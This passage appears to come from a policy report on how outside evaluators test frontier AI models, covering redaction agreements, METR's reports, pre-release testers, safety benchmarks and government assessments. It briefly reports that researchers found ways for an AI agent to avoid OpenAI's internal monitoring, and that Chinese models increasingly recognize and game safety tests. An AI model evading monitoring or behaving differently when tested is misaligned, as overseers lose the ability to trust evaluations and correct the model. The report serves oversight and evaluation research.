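| METR's research assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic | Any non-public information | METR can say when its findings depend on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research pilot, announced November 2026 | OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
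| Transluce pilot, from December 2026 | OpenAI | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Under the newer agreements, a company can remove evidence but can't easily hide that it did so. This helps readers most when the evaluator can say which conclusion the missing evidence supported, because readers would learn little from being told only that "some material was removed."

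Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has clearly better terms. Anthropic lets METR into its offices on terms closer to an employee's, but it then cut most of METR's best evidence. OpenAI gives its evaluators narrower access and told Apollo Research that it won't remove a finding merely for being unfavorable. The *Frontier Risk Report* shows that Google and Meta shared internal models and wanted to approve each disclosure, but it can't show how they would treat an evaluator working in their offices.

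All the companies in the table keep some power over non-public information. The open letter's signatories would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost anything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask for cuts almost anywhere in the report.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. That is better than arguing with the contact person who asked for the redaction, but the committee is part of the foundation's board, not an outside judge.

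### The October dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

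Outsiders can't decide who is right without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company can legitimately fire someone for leaking secrets to an evaluator, even an evaluator it invited. But the dismissals could hurt outside testing even if they were justified, because employees who are unsure what they can share may avoid evaluators altogether. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

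Pre-approved conversations may partly solve this problem. An engineer whom OpenAI has cleared to talk to Apollo Research has less to fear than one who has to guess whether talking is allowed. But engineers who haven't been cleared have a clearer reason than before to stay silent.

### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Evaluators who hope to test a company's model next year face the same pressure to please the company as researchers who rely on its credits, and they can't buy the access elsewhere. They may choose a question less likely to produce damaging results, or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement, without readers knowing.

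Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. For the same reason, Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

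Evaluators can protect some of their independence by refusing payment. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce isn't accepting any for its pilot, although OpenAI still covers Transluce's computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Refusing payment keeps salaries out of the negotiation, but it doesn't solve the main problem, because unpaid evaluators also need the developer's permission to run further tests.

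Disclosure works better. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. As long as the pilot continues, readers will be able to see whether OpenAI starts refusing requests after a critical report.

METR also publishes its reviews in a way that would expose some kinds of softening. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared an unredacted version, dated February 11, and a revised one, dated March 3. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. If METR had dropped a criticism between the two reviews after talking to Anthropic, readers could have found the change by comparing them.

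METR's published work is the best evidence that it isn't too soft on AI companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim. It found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In addition, it had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

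METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI also kept working with METR after criticism. In October, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that researchers from METR and Redwood Research had found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI announced METR's new assessment less than a month later.

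These cases show that a company can tolerate serious criticism of its methods. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release. They also come from companies that chose to invite METR, which may be the ones most willing to accept criticism. There is also no way to count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to write down.

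Even an evaluator willing to criticize a developer depends on what the developer shows it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that METR had seen some evidence that Anthropic left out of its report, but doesn't assess whether the omission was appropriate. An evaluator that works from documents the developer selects can catch a bad argument more easily than a missing fact. This is a good reason to embed evaluators within the company, where they have a better chance of learning what to ask for.

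Access alone doesn't make a finding reliable, however. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Private assessments are hard to repeat because another group would need access to the same internal models and records. If METR misread the evidence that Anthropic redacted, an outside expert could discover the mistake only if Anthropic shared that evidence with them too.

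## Which developers' models have been tested by outsiders

Outsiders have done some safety testing on every leading developer's models, but the kind of testing varies widely. METR has published detailed evaluations of models from four developers, mostly OpenAI and Anthropic. Named outside testers tested the newest flagship models of four of the nine leading developers before release, and public benchmarks covered eight of the nine after release. The US government has published more about Chinese models than about American ones.

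### METR's evaluation reports

In November 2026, METR's public list had 15 evaluation reports, the earliest from March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. It produced the other three, on DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, without company involvement.

| Year | OpenAI only | Anthropic only | OpenAI and Anthropic | DeepSeek or Qwen | Total |
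|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2026, to November | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

OpenAI's models appear in nine reports on the list and Anthropic's in five, counting reports that cover both companies in each total. The list has no reports on models from Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Moonshot or Z.ai.

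The three reports on Chinese models date from February to June 2025. In the last of them, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work autonomously about as well as the best models of late 2024. An evaluator with limited staff could reasonably give lower priority to models that lag this much, so part of the gap in outside testing between DeepSeek and OpenAI may reflect a difference in risk.

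METR kept studying OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, even though the number of reports fell from nine in 2025 to two. It spent much of the year examining whole companies, through the *Frontier Risk Report*, its assessment of Anthropic's research and its October report on OpenAI's internal monitoring. It also ran a similar exercise on Anthropic's monitoring systems. A developer's coverage counts only tests of individual models, so it doesn't include any of this work.

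METR has worked with more companies than the list suggests. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and xAI has given it access and free tokens. Four of these six companies have no evaluation report on the list. The list doesn't show whether METR tested those four companies' models without publishing the results, used the access for other research, or never ran a full evaluation.

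### METR's time horizons

METR covers more developers in its time-horizon measurements. From March 2025 to May 2026, the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists eight models from OpenAI, six from Anthropic, two each from Google and DeepSeek, one each from xAI and Moonshot, and an unspecified number of Qwen models. It lists none from Meta, Mistral or Z.ai.

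These measurements of ability help show whether a model could do serious damage by itself, but not whether it would refuse a criminal's request. To produce a single number, METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, and then several people check the runs that look like cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. With an open-weight model, METR must first find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and stores no data, because the test tasks are secret.

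METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record. METR has limited capacity, tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy risks, and sometimes picks a model out of curiosity. It names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without estimates. Two of these come from the developers it has tested most.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR was short of capacity and already busy with a longer joint project. Without that explanation, a reader might have taken the missing estimate to mean that OpenAI had refused access.

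### Named testers before release

The Future of Life Institute's index gives the widest comparison of testing before release. In April 2026, the institute chose nine companies based on their position on a public leaderboard, continued investment in leading models, and region. It searched public documents and emailed each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The institute couldn't verify individual claims, so it had to assume that official reports were truthful.

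Comparing this edition with the Future of Life Institute's previous one, from late 2025, shows how quickly the picture can change.

| Developer | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: AISI and Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7: AISI |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: nine named groups | GPT-5.5: seven named groups |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed groups | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
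| Meta | Llama 4: none reported | Muse Spark: eight named groups |
| xAI | Grok 4: unnamed groups | Grok 4.1: none reported |
| DeepSeek | R1: none reported | V4: none reported |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: none reported | Qwen 3.5 Max: none reported |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: a Chinese state institute | GLM-5: none commissioned |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Mistral Large 3: none reported |

Meta went from no reported testers to the longest list of any developer. xAI went from some reported testers to none, but this may reflect only less disclosure. The evidence for outside testing of Grok 4 came from xAI's own survey answers, and in 2026 xAI did not return the survey for the first time. The institute also found nothing about outside testers in the document xAI published with Grok 4.1. For xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, "none reported" is therefore weaker evidence of no outside testing than Z.ai's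 direct statement that it had commissioned no such tests.

Even Z.ai's statement leaves some doubt about which model it covers. The questionnaire, as the institute printed it, still lists GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's leading model. If Z.ai was answering about that model, it contradicted what it had said a few months earlier. It was probably answering about GLM-5, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered about their newer models.

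### Who counts as an outsider

The number of outside groups a developer names is a poor measure of how much independent testing its model received. Meta named eight for Muse Spark: Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio and Frontier Design. Meta says the last four helped with its biosecurity work, including designing experiments and interpreting results. Some of that work sounds more like advice to Meta than independent testing.

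The survey asked about organizations with no financial or governance ties to the developer, but two testers had such ties. Scale AI tested whether Meta's Muse Spark resisted harmful requests, and Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Microsoft's red team was among the nine groups that tested GPT-5, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Both teams may have done careful work, but Meta and Microsoft each had an interest in the results.

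OpenAI was more forthcoming about such ties. It told the institute that CAISI, AISI and METR had no financial ties to it and didn't depend on it commercially. For Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, it said only that there were no governance ties. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, so by OpenAI's account, only the two government institutes, CAISI and AISI, both tested the model and met all three standards of independence. OpenAI's answer didn't mention the other two groups, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to jailbreak the model.

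Anthropic named only AISI as an outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, but AISI is a government body with no commercial stake in the result. Meta ranks first among the four developers by number of testers and Anthropic ranks last, but that number is a poor measure of how well each model was tested.

The testers also looked at different dangers, so a developer can have good outside coverage of one danger and none of another. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 for cyber skills and signs of misalignment. The institute lists no outside organization that tested it for biological risks, although Anthropic's own evaluation used nine biology experts and two chemists. Outsiders tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber abilities and for scheming. Google DeepMind reported the broadest range of tests, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control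 and harmful manipulation.

A few evaluators do much of this testing. Across the two editions, Apollo Research tested at least one model from each of the four developers with named testers. It reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the models it used for comparison. Irregular and SecureBio are each listed as testers for both OpenAI and Meta. If one of these groups tends to miss a certain kind of problem, that problem may go undetected in several companies' models.

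Outsiders rarely check the developers' own tests. Among the nine companies, the institute found none that had commissioned independent experts to verify its internal evaluations of dangerous capabilities for the models examined. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research comes close, but it covered an earlier risk report, not the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

### Benchmarks after release

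Once a model is on sale, academics can run standard sets of questions on it without asking the developer to take part. The Future of Life Institute collected results from four such sets in May 2026:

- Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, including resistance to jailbreaks and social bias.
- Stanford's AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts across 314 categories of risk and measures how often a model appropriately refuses.
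- TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to assess qualities such as truthfulness, privacy and fairness.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can hijack it when it works as an agent.

| Developer | Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
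| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

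This is nearly the reverse of the pre-release record. All five developers that had no named tester before release have scores on all four sets, while Meta, which had eight testing groups, has no scores on any of them.

But benchmarks can't replace the tests those five developers lack. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the best score on AIR-Bench, which mostly rewards refusing, but it scored 75.8 on the dashboard's test of attacks on agents, far worse than GPT-5.5's 41.5. Alibaba's model had the best HELM Safety score, but the dashboard has no result for it on the agent test, so its dashboard average covers only five of the six tests.

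HELM Safety has a similar gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on its multiple-choice questions about social bias. Each question has three options, so guessing would get about a third right. The scoring software probably couldn't read Gemini's answers. The table's average of 0.87 matches the mean of the other four tests; including the zero would lower it to 0.70. A human evaluator who spent a day with the model would probably have noticed the problem.

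### What governments have published

CAISI's public reports focus heavily on Chinese models. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Just Security, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025.

In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI concluded that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was weaker than leading American models at cyber and software tasks and was heavily censored in Chinese, though much less so in English. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. In July, NIST (2026) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more favorably on one point, finding that it seemed potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had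 tested. NIST added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can still get around its safeguards.

The fifth report was a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with AISI. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026, and the two institutes published their results on July 23, four days before the deadline that Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests:

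- On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.
- In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

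Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, so refusals shouldn't have held those models back in the comparison. But because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests on it, and they based its overall cyber rating on the first test alone. The report is therefore not a general assessment of the model's safety.

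NIST's news list also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It includes one pre-release test of an American developer's model, which CAISI ran jointly with AISI when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The other items about American developers are mostly agreements, guidelines and research methods. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so most of its work is not public.

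CAISI's mandate helps explain its interest in Chinese models. The center, which NIST has since renamed, is to assess the abilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems and look for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversary systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also supposed to help secure American dominance of international standards. These duties give CAISI a reason to publicize weaknesses in Chinese models that it doesn't have for American ones. Its measurements may still be sound, and the finding about GLM-5.2 shows that it sometimes reports favorable results for Chinese models.

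AISI's record used to have the opposite slant. A former US State Department official who led its AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone AISI assessment. The official complains that international testers have given China "a free pass". The article also argues for weakening China's AI industry, so it isn't a neutral survey, but its claim about AISI is specific enough to check.

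Some test results go unpublished for reasons unrelated to access. CAISI reportedly tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. Governments also choose to keep some results on American models private. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to share their full findings publicly, and gave certain CAISI and AISI tests as examples. A missing government report therefore doesn't show that the developer blocked it.

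### Testing inside China

Chinese institutions also test models, but there is little evidence about individual models. In late 2025, Z.ai said that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to China's industry ministry, had evaluated GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues". Z.ai reported unusually open terms: a version without refusal training, no limit on queries, and freedom for the evaluators to publish without its approval. The Future of Life Institute relied only on Z.ai's account and cited no report by the academy. If the academy didn't publish its results, the test would not add to Z.ai's coverage, even if the terms were as open as Z.ai said.

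Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A Chinese model could do well on those and still help someone attack a company network, the risk that AISI and CAISI tested.

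Private researchers have also begun to study whether Chinese models can tell when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that a research lab found these models had gone, within a few months, from almost never recognizing a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Simple benchmarks may therefore become less reliable for developers whose models get little other outside testing.

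### The record by developer

The table combines these records. The METR columns show the number of reports and models, and the index column shows how many groups tested each developer's flagship model before release. The last column lists institutes that tested a developer's model before release or published an assessment devoted to it. It therefore excludes AISI's broader comparison of open-weight and closed models.

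| Developer | METR evaluation reports | METR time horizons, March 2025 to May 2026 | Took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Named testers before release, July 2026 index | Benchmark sets with a score | Government institutes that tested a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 8 | Yes | 7 | 4 | AISI, CAISI |
| Anthropic | 5 | 6 | Yes | 1 | 4 | AISI |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 2 | Yes | 3 | 4 | None named |
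| Meta | 0 | 0 | Yes | 8 | 0 | None named |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | No | None reported | 4 | None named |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 | No | None reported | 4 | CAISI |
| Alibaba | 1 | Number not given | No | None reported | 4 | None named |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | No | None commissioned | 4 | CAISI |
| Moonshot | 0 | 1 | No | Not in the index | Not in the index | AISI, CAISI |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | No | None reported | 4 | None named |

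OpenAI has the fullest record, with entries in every column. Anyone can download Mistral's leading model, but Mistral has the thinnest record, and the only outside tests of that model in these records are the four benchmark sets. xAI's record is nearly as thin, with one METR measurement, of Grok 4 in July 2025. METR has published more reports on DeepSeek's models than on Google's and Meta's combined, all without DeepSeek's involvement.

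The index makes it possible to calculate coverage across the industry, taking one flagship model from each of the nine developers:

- Named outside testers before release: 4/9, or 44%
- A score on at least one benchmark set: 8/9, or 89%
- Either of these: 9/9, or 100%

The last figure is generous, because for three developers the benchmark teams tested a newer model than the one the institute checked for pre-release testing: Grok 4.3 instead of Grok 4.1, GLM-5.1 instead of GLM-5, and Qwen3.6 Max instead of Qwen 3.5 Max. If only tests of the same model count, coverage falls to 6/9, or 67%. It would fall further if tests counted only when the outsiders published their own findings, since Google DeepMind published only its own summary of its testers' findings.

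All these figures give an automated run of a few thousand prompts the same weight as METR's three weeks with GPT-5, so Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.5 count as equally well covered.

The records also stop at different dates. The index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, the time-horizon log ends in May, and METR's list runs to November. The index therefore omits SecureBio's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would also omit any test of a new Grok or Mistral model that autumn.

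None of these sources counts academic papers, which describe much of the testing researchers do through public APIs and on downloaded weights. Counting them would probably improve Meta's record, because Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama was among the models researchers studied most.

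## Whether access terms cause the gaps in testing

A developer can have strict access terms and few outside tests without one causing the other. The argument that terms cause the gaps in testing rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders can test a model only if they have usable access to it.
2. Developers' terms give outsiders different amounts of usable access.
3. Evaluators respond by testing more, or more deeply, where access is easier.
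4. Nothing else explains the pattern.

The second premise is the least open to doubt, since usage policies, testing periods and private agreements all differ between companies. The fourth premise is stronger than the argument needs. Access terms could cause part of a gap while money or politics causes the rest, so it would be enough to show that the other explanations leave part of the gap unexplained.

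### What counts as usable access

The first premise is less obvious than it sounds, because access that suits a customer may be useless to a tester. Meta sells a "contributor" version of its Muse Spark 1.2 model at a heavy discount in exchange for permission to train future models on users' prompts and the model's answers. An evaluator with secret test questions has to pay full price, because if she used the discounted version, the next model might learn the answers.

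Testing downloaded weights also has hardware costs. Meta's Muse Spark Open, now available for download, has 816 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so an evaluator needs at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model.

Private access takes up staff time. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers on an evaluation may see an unreleased model's answers. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and each evaluation gets its own secret copy of the testing code. A small group therefore has good reason to prefer models that don't require these precautions.

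### Meta before and after Muse Spark

Meta is the best test of the third premise because it changed its access route while other developers mostly kept theirs.

| Date | How outsiders could reach Meta's leading model |
|---|---|
| Until April 2026 | Llama 4: anyone outside the excluded regions could download the weights |
| April 8, 2026 | Muse Spark: Meta's own app and website, plus a private API preview for selected users |
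| July 9, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1: paid public API, for developers in the US |
| After August 10, 2026 | Later versions through the API, and Muse Spark Open as a download |

In November 2025, Llama 4 Maverick had scores on both of Stanford's safety benchmarks, with 0.91 on HELM Safety (Future of Life Institute, *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark*, 2025) and 0.71 on AIR-Bench (Future of Life Institute, *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark*, 2025). By the end of May 2026, Muse Spark had no score on either of these or on the other two benchmark sets in the Future of Life Institute's July index.

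Seven other developers appear in both editions of the index. The table shows how many of the possible scores on Stanford's two benchmarks each group had, counting scores for any of a developer's models.

| | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Seven other developers | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

Meta lost its scores, while coverage of the other developers became complete except for two HELM Safety results missing in 2025, those for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Anyone could download GLM-4.6, so a model can also go unscored for reasons unrelated to its developer's access terms.

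The index marks Muse Spark's scores "Not available" and gives no reason, but the model had no public API at the time. CCStartup's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* (2026) reports that on June 3, the day the institute stopped collecting evidence, a Meta spokesperson told Reuters that some early partners were testing the API and that Meta expected to release it that month.

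Benchmark teams need to send thousands of requests automatically. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), for example, runs the models itself for its dashboard, according to issue 66 of its newsletter (*AISN #66*). Typing AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts into Meta's website by hand would have taken about 95 hours at one a minute. It would also have tested Meta's finished assistant, including any instructions and filters Meta had added, rather than the model alone.

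The missing API is very probably the reason for Muse Spark's missing scores, although the index doesn't confirm it. Delay is a poor explanation, because DeepSeek released V4 after Muse Spark, and V4 Pro had scores on all four sets by the end of May. Lack of interest is also unlikely, since The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported at launch that independent testing showed Muse Spark closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

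That independent testing also shows that some outsiders could measure the model's abilities without a public API. Scale AI published a safety score as well. By early June, Muse Spark had an average risk score of 20.2 on the company's *Fortress* benchmark, which has more than 1,000 prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime. Llama 4 Maverick scored 40.1 (lower is better). These records contain no other safety benchmark score published for Muse Spark before its public API, and Meta partly owned Scale AI.

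Testing before release moved in the opposite direction, from no reported testers for Llama 4 to eight groups for Muse Spark. This doesn't show that closing the weights caused the increase, because much else had changed. Meta had reorganized its AI labs after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta also admitted using special unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark results. This history gave Meta reason to want outside testers whether or not it published the weights.

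The public API finally opened in July. De Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026), in *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*, describe it as self-serve, so American evaluators no longer needed Meta to select them. Quartz (2026) gives the price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, with $20 in free credits for new accounts. If an AIR-Bench prompt uses 200 tokens of input and 800 of output, running the whole set once costs:

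5,694 × (200 × $1.25 + 800 × $4.25) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $21

The free credits would nearly cover that, though grading the answers costs extra. New tests were also more useful by then, because Meta's April safety assessment (*Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*) covered the model's use within Meta AI, while version 1.1 let outside developers connect it to their own tools.

In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). If access was the obstacle to testing, Muse models should have started to appear on the four benchmark sets in the second half of 2026. The July index is too early to show whether they did. If they are still missing a year after the API opened, access will look like a much weaker explanation for the gap.

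### METR and models anyone can download

METR's three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models show that evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's help, but they have to wait for the release. METR published its report on DeepSeek-R1 on March 5, 2025, more than a month after the model came out. OpenAI shared GPT-5 with METR before release, and METR published its report on release day.

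METR last reported on a Chinese model in June 2025. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have all published the weights of stronger models since then. METR's access to Chinese models therefore got no worse, so something else must explain why the reports stopped.

One likely reason for the gaps is that METR changed its plans. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would periodically assess whole companies, in partnership with them, instead of focusing on single models. By mid-2026, METR considered this approach "much more promising" for judging misalignment risk than testing one model at its release, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026).

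The new approach makes METR more dependent on developers. To assess a company, METR needs to know which models staff use internally, what they use them for, and how the company monitors them. DeepSeek's published weights don't contain this information. An evaluator that wants to study DeepSeek as METR has studied Anthropic would need DeepSeek's cooperation, even though it can download the models freely.

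Llama is another reason to doubt that easy access is enough to get a model tested. METR's log of time-horizon measurements from March 2025 to May 2026 contains no Llama model, though METR could have downloaded one at any time. The benchmark teams did test Llama 4, so the same access led to tests by one kind of evaluator but not another.

### xAI's access without a report

METR names xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have given it access and free tokens, but its list of evaluation reports includes none on an xAI model. It is possible, though speculative, that METR tested Grok and xAI stopped it from publishing the results.

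METR tested Grok 4 and added its time horizon to METR's website on July 20, 2025, 11 days after the date in the version's name. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists Grok 4 among its "other evaluations", together with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and two Claude models. METR says its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. METR is therefore unlikely to be withholding finished time-horizon estimates for public Grok models.

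Neither xAI nor Google has a full report, although Google gave METR much deeper access in early 2026. METR writes these reports partly to try out arrangements between developers and outside evaluators, so a company without such an arrangement is less likely to get a report, even if METR can use its models for free.

In early December 2026, METR still didn't include xAI among the companies it had partnered with on risk assessments. METR may never have asked, or xAI may have declined. xAI could also have joined the *Frontier Risk Report* and dropped out, because METR let companies leave silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but a silent exit wouldn't appear in the report.

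METR doesn't say what kind of access xAI provided. If it was only free use of the public API, METR saved money but could do only what any paying customer could. The case shows that free tokens don't guarantee a report, but it is weak evidence of what METR would have done if xAI had given it access to unreleased Grok models and internal records, and permission to publish.

### Rival explanations

Each of the main rivals to the access explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

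| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators follow the most capable or most used models | The leading developers get similar attention, and weaker ones get less | OpenAI and Anthropic have far more METR reports than Mistral | Google has no METR report; Mistral had four benchmark scores when Muse Spark had none |
| Evaluators lack money and staff | Cheap tests are common, expensive ones are rare, and even open doors go unused | METR skipped GPT-5.5 despite early access | A general shortage doesn't explain why one developer gets more tests than another |
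| Location and politics matter | Governments treat models differently by country, even if the access is the same | CAISI published five reports on Chinese open-weight models and none on Mistral's | University benchmark teams covered American, Chinese and French models alike |
| Safety-minded developers invite testers | The same companies have good safety policies and many outside tests | The four developers with named testers also had the best safety frameworks | Meta's record on public benchmarks got worse as its safety policies improved |
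| Some tests stay unpublished | The gaps would change if private results came out | Most of CAISI's evaluations are private | This can't explain missing scores on public benchmarks that publish their results |

Capability is probably the strongest alternative to access terms as an explanation for which models METR chooses. METR studies whether AI systems could escape human control, so it makes sense to start with the models that are best at working alone. But capability can't explain why METR has written nine reports that cover OpenAI's models and none on Google's, whose Gemini models are also among the leaders. The gap is partly due to the list counting only reports, since METR measured several Gemini models without writing reports on them.

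Capability explains the benchmark scores even less well. Mistral Large 3 had the worst average in the index on all four sets, and the institute included Mistral partly to represent every leading region. If benchmark teams chose models by capability alone, they would have scored Muse Spark first.

Lack of money is now a weaker explanation for gaps in METR's testing, because METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 118 limited audits at $600,000 each, the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. However, METR also spends money on other research, and skilled staff are harder to get quickly. Smaller groups may not have comparable funding.

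A shortage of evaluators' time can also make access terms matter more. An evaluator who can run two tests a month and has ten models to choose from will tend to pick the two that are easiest to set up. With unlimited staff, she might also negotiate access to the other eight. The shortage and the difference in terms cause this gap together, so it makes little sense to call either one the real cause.

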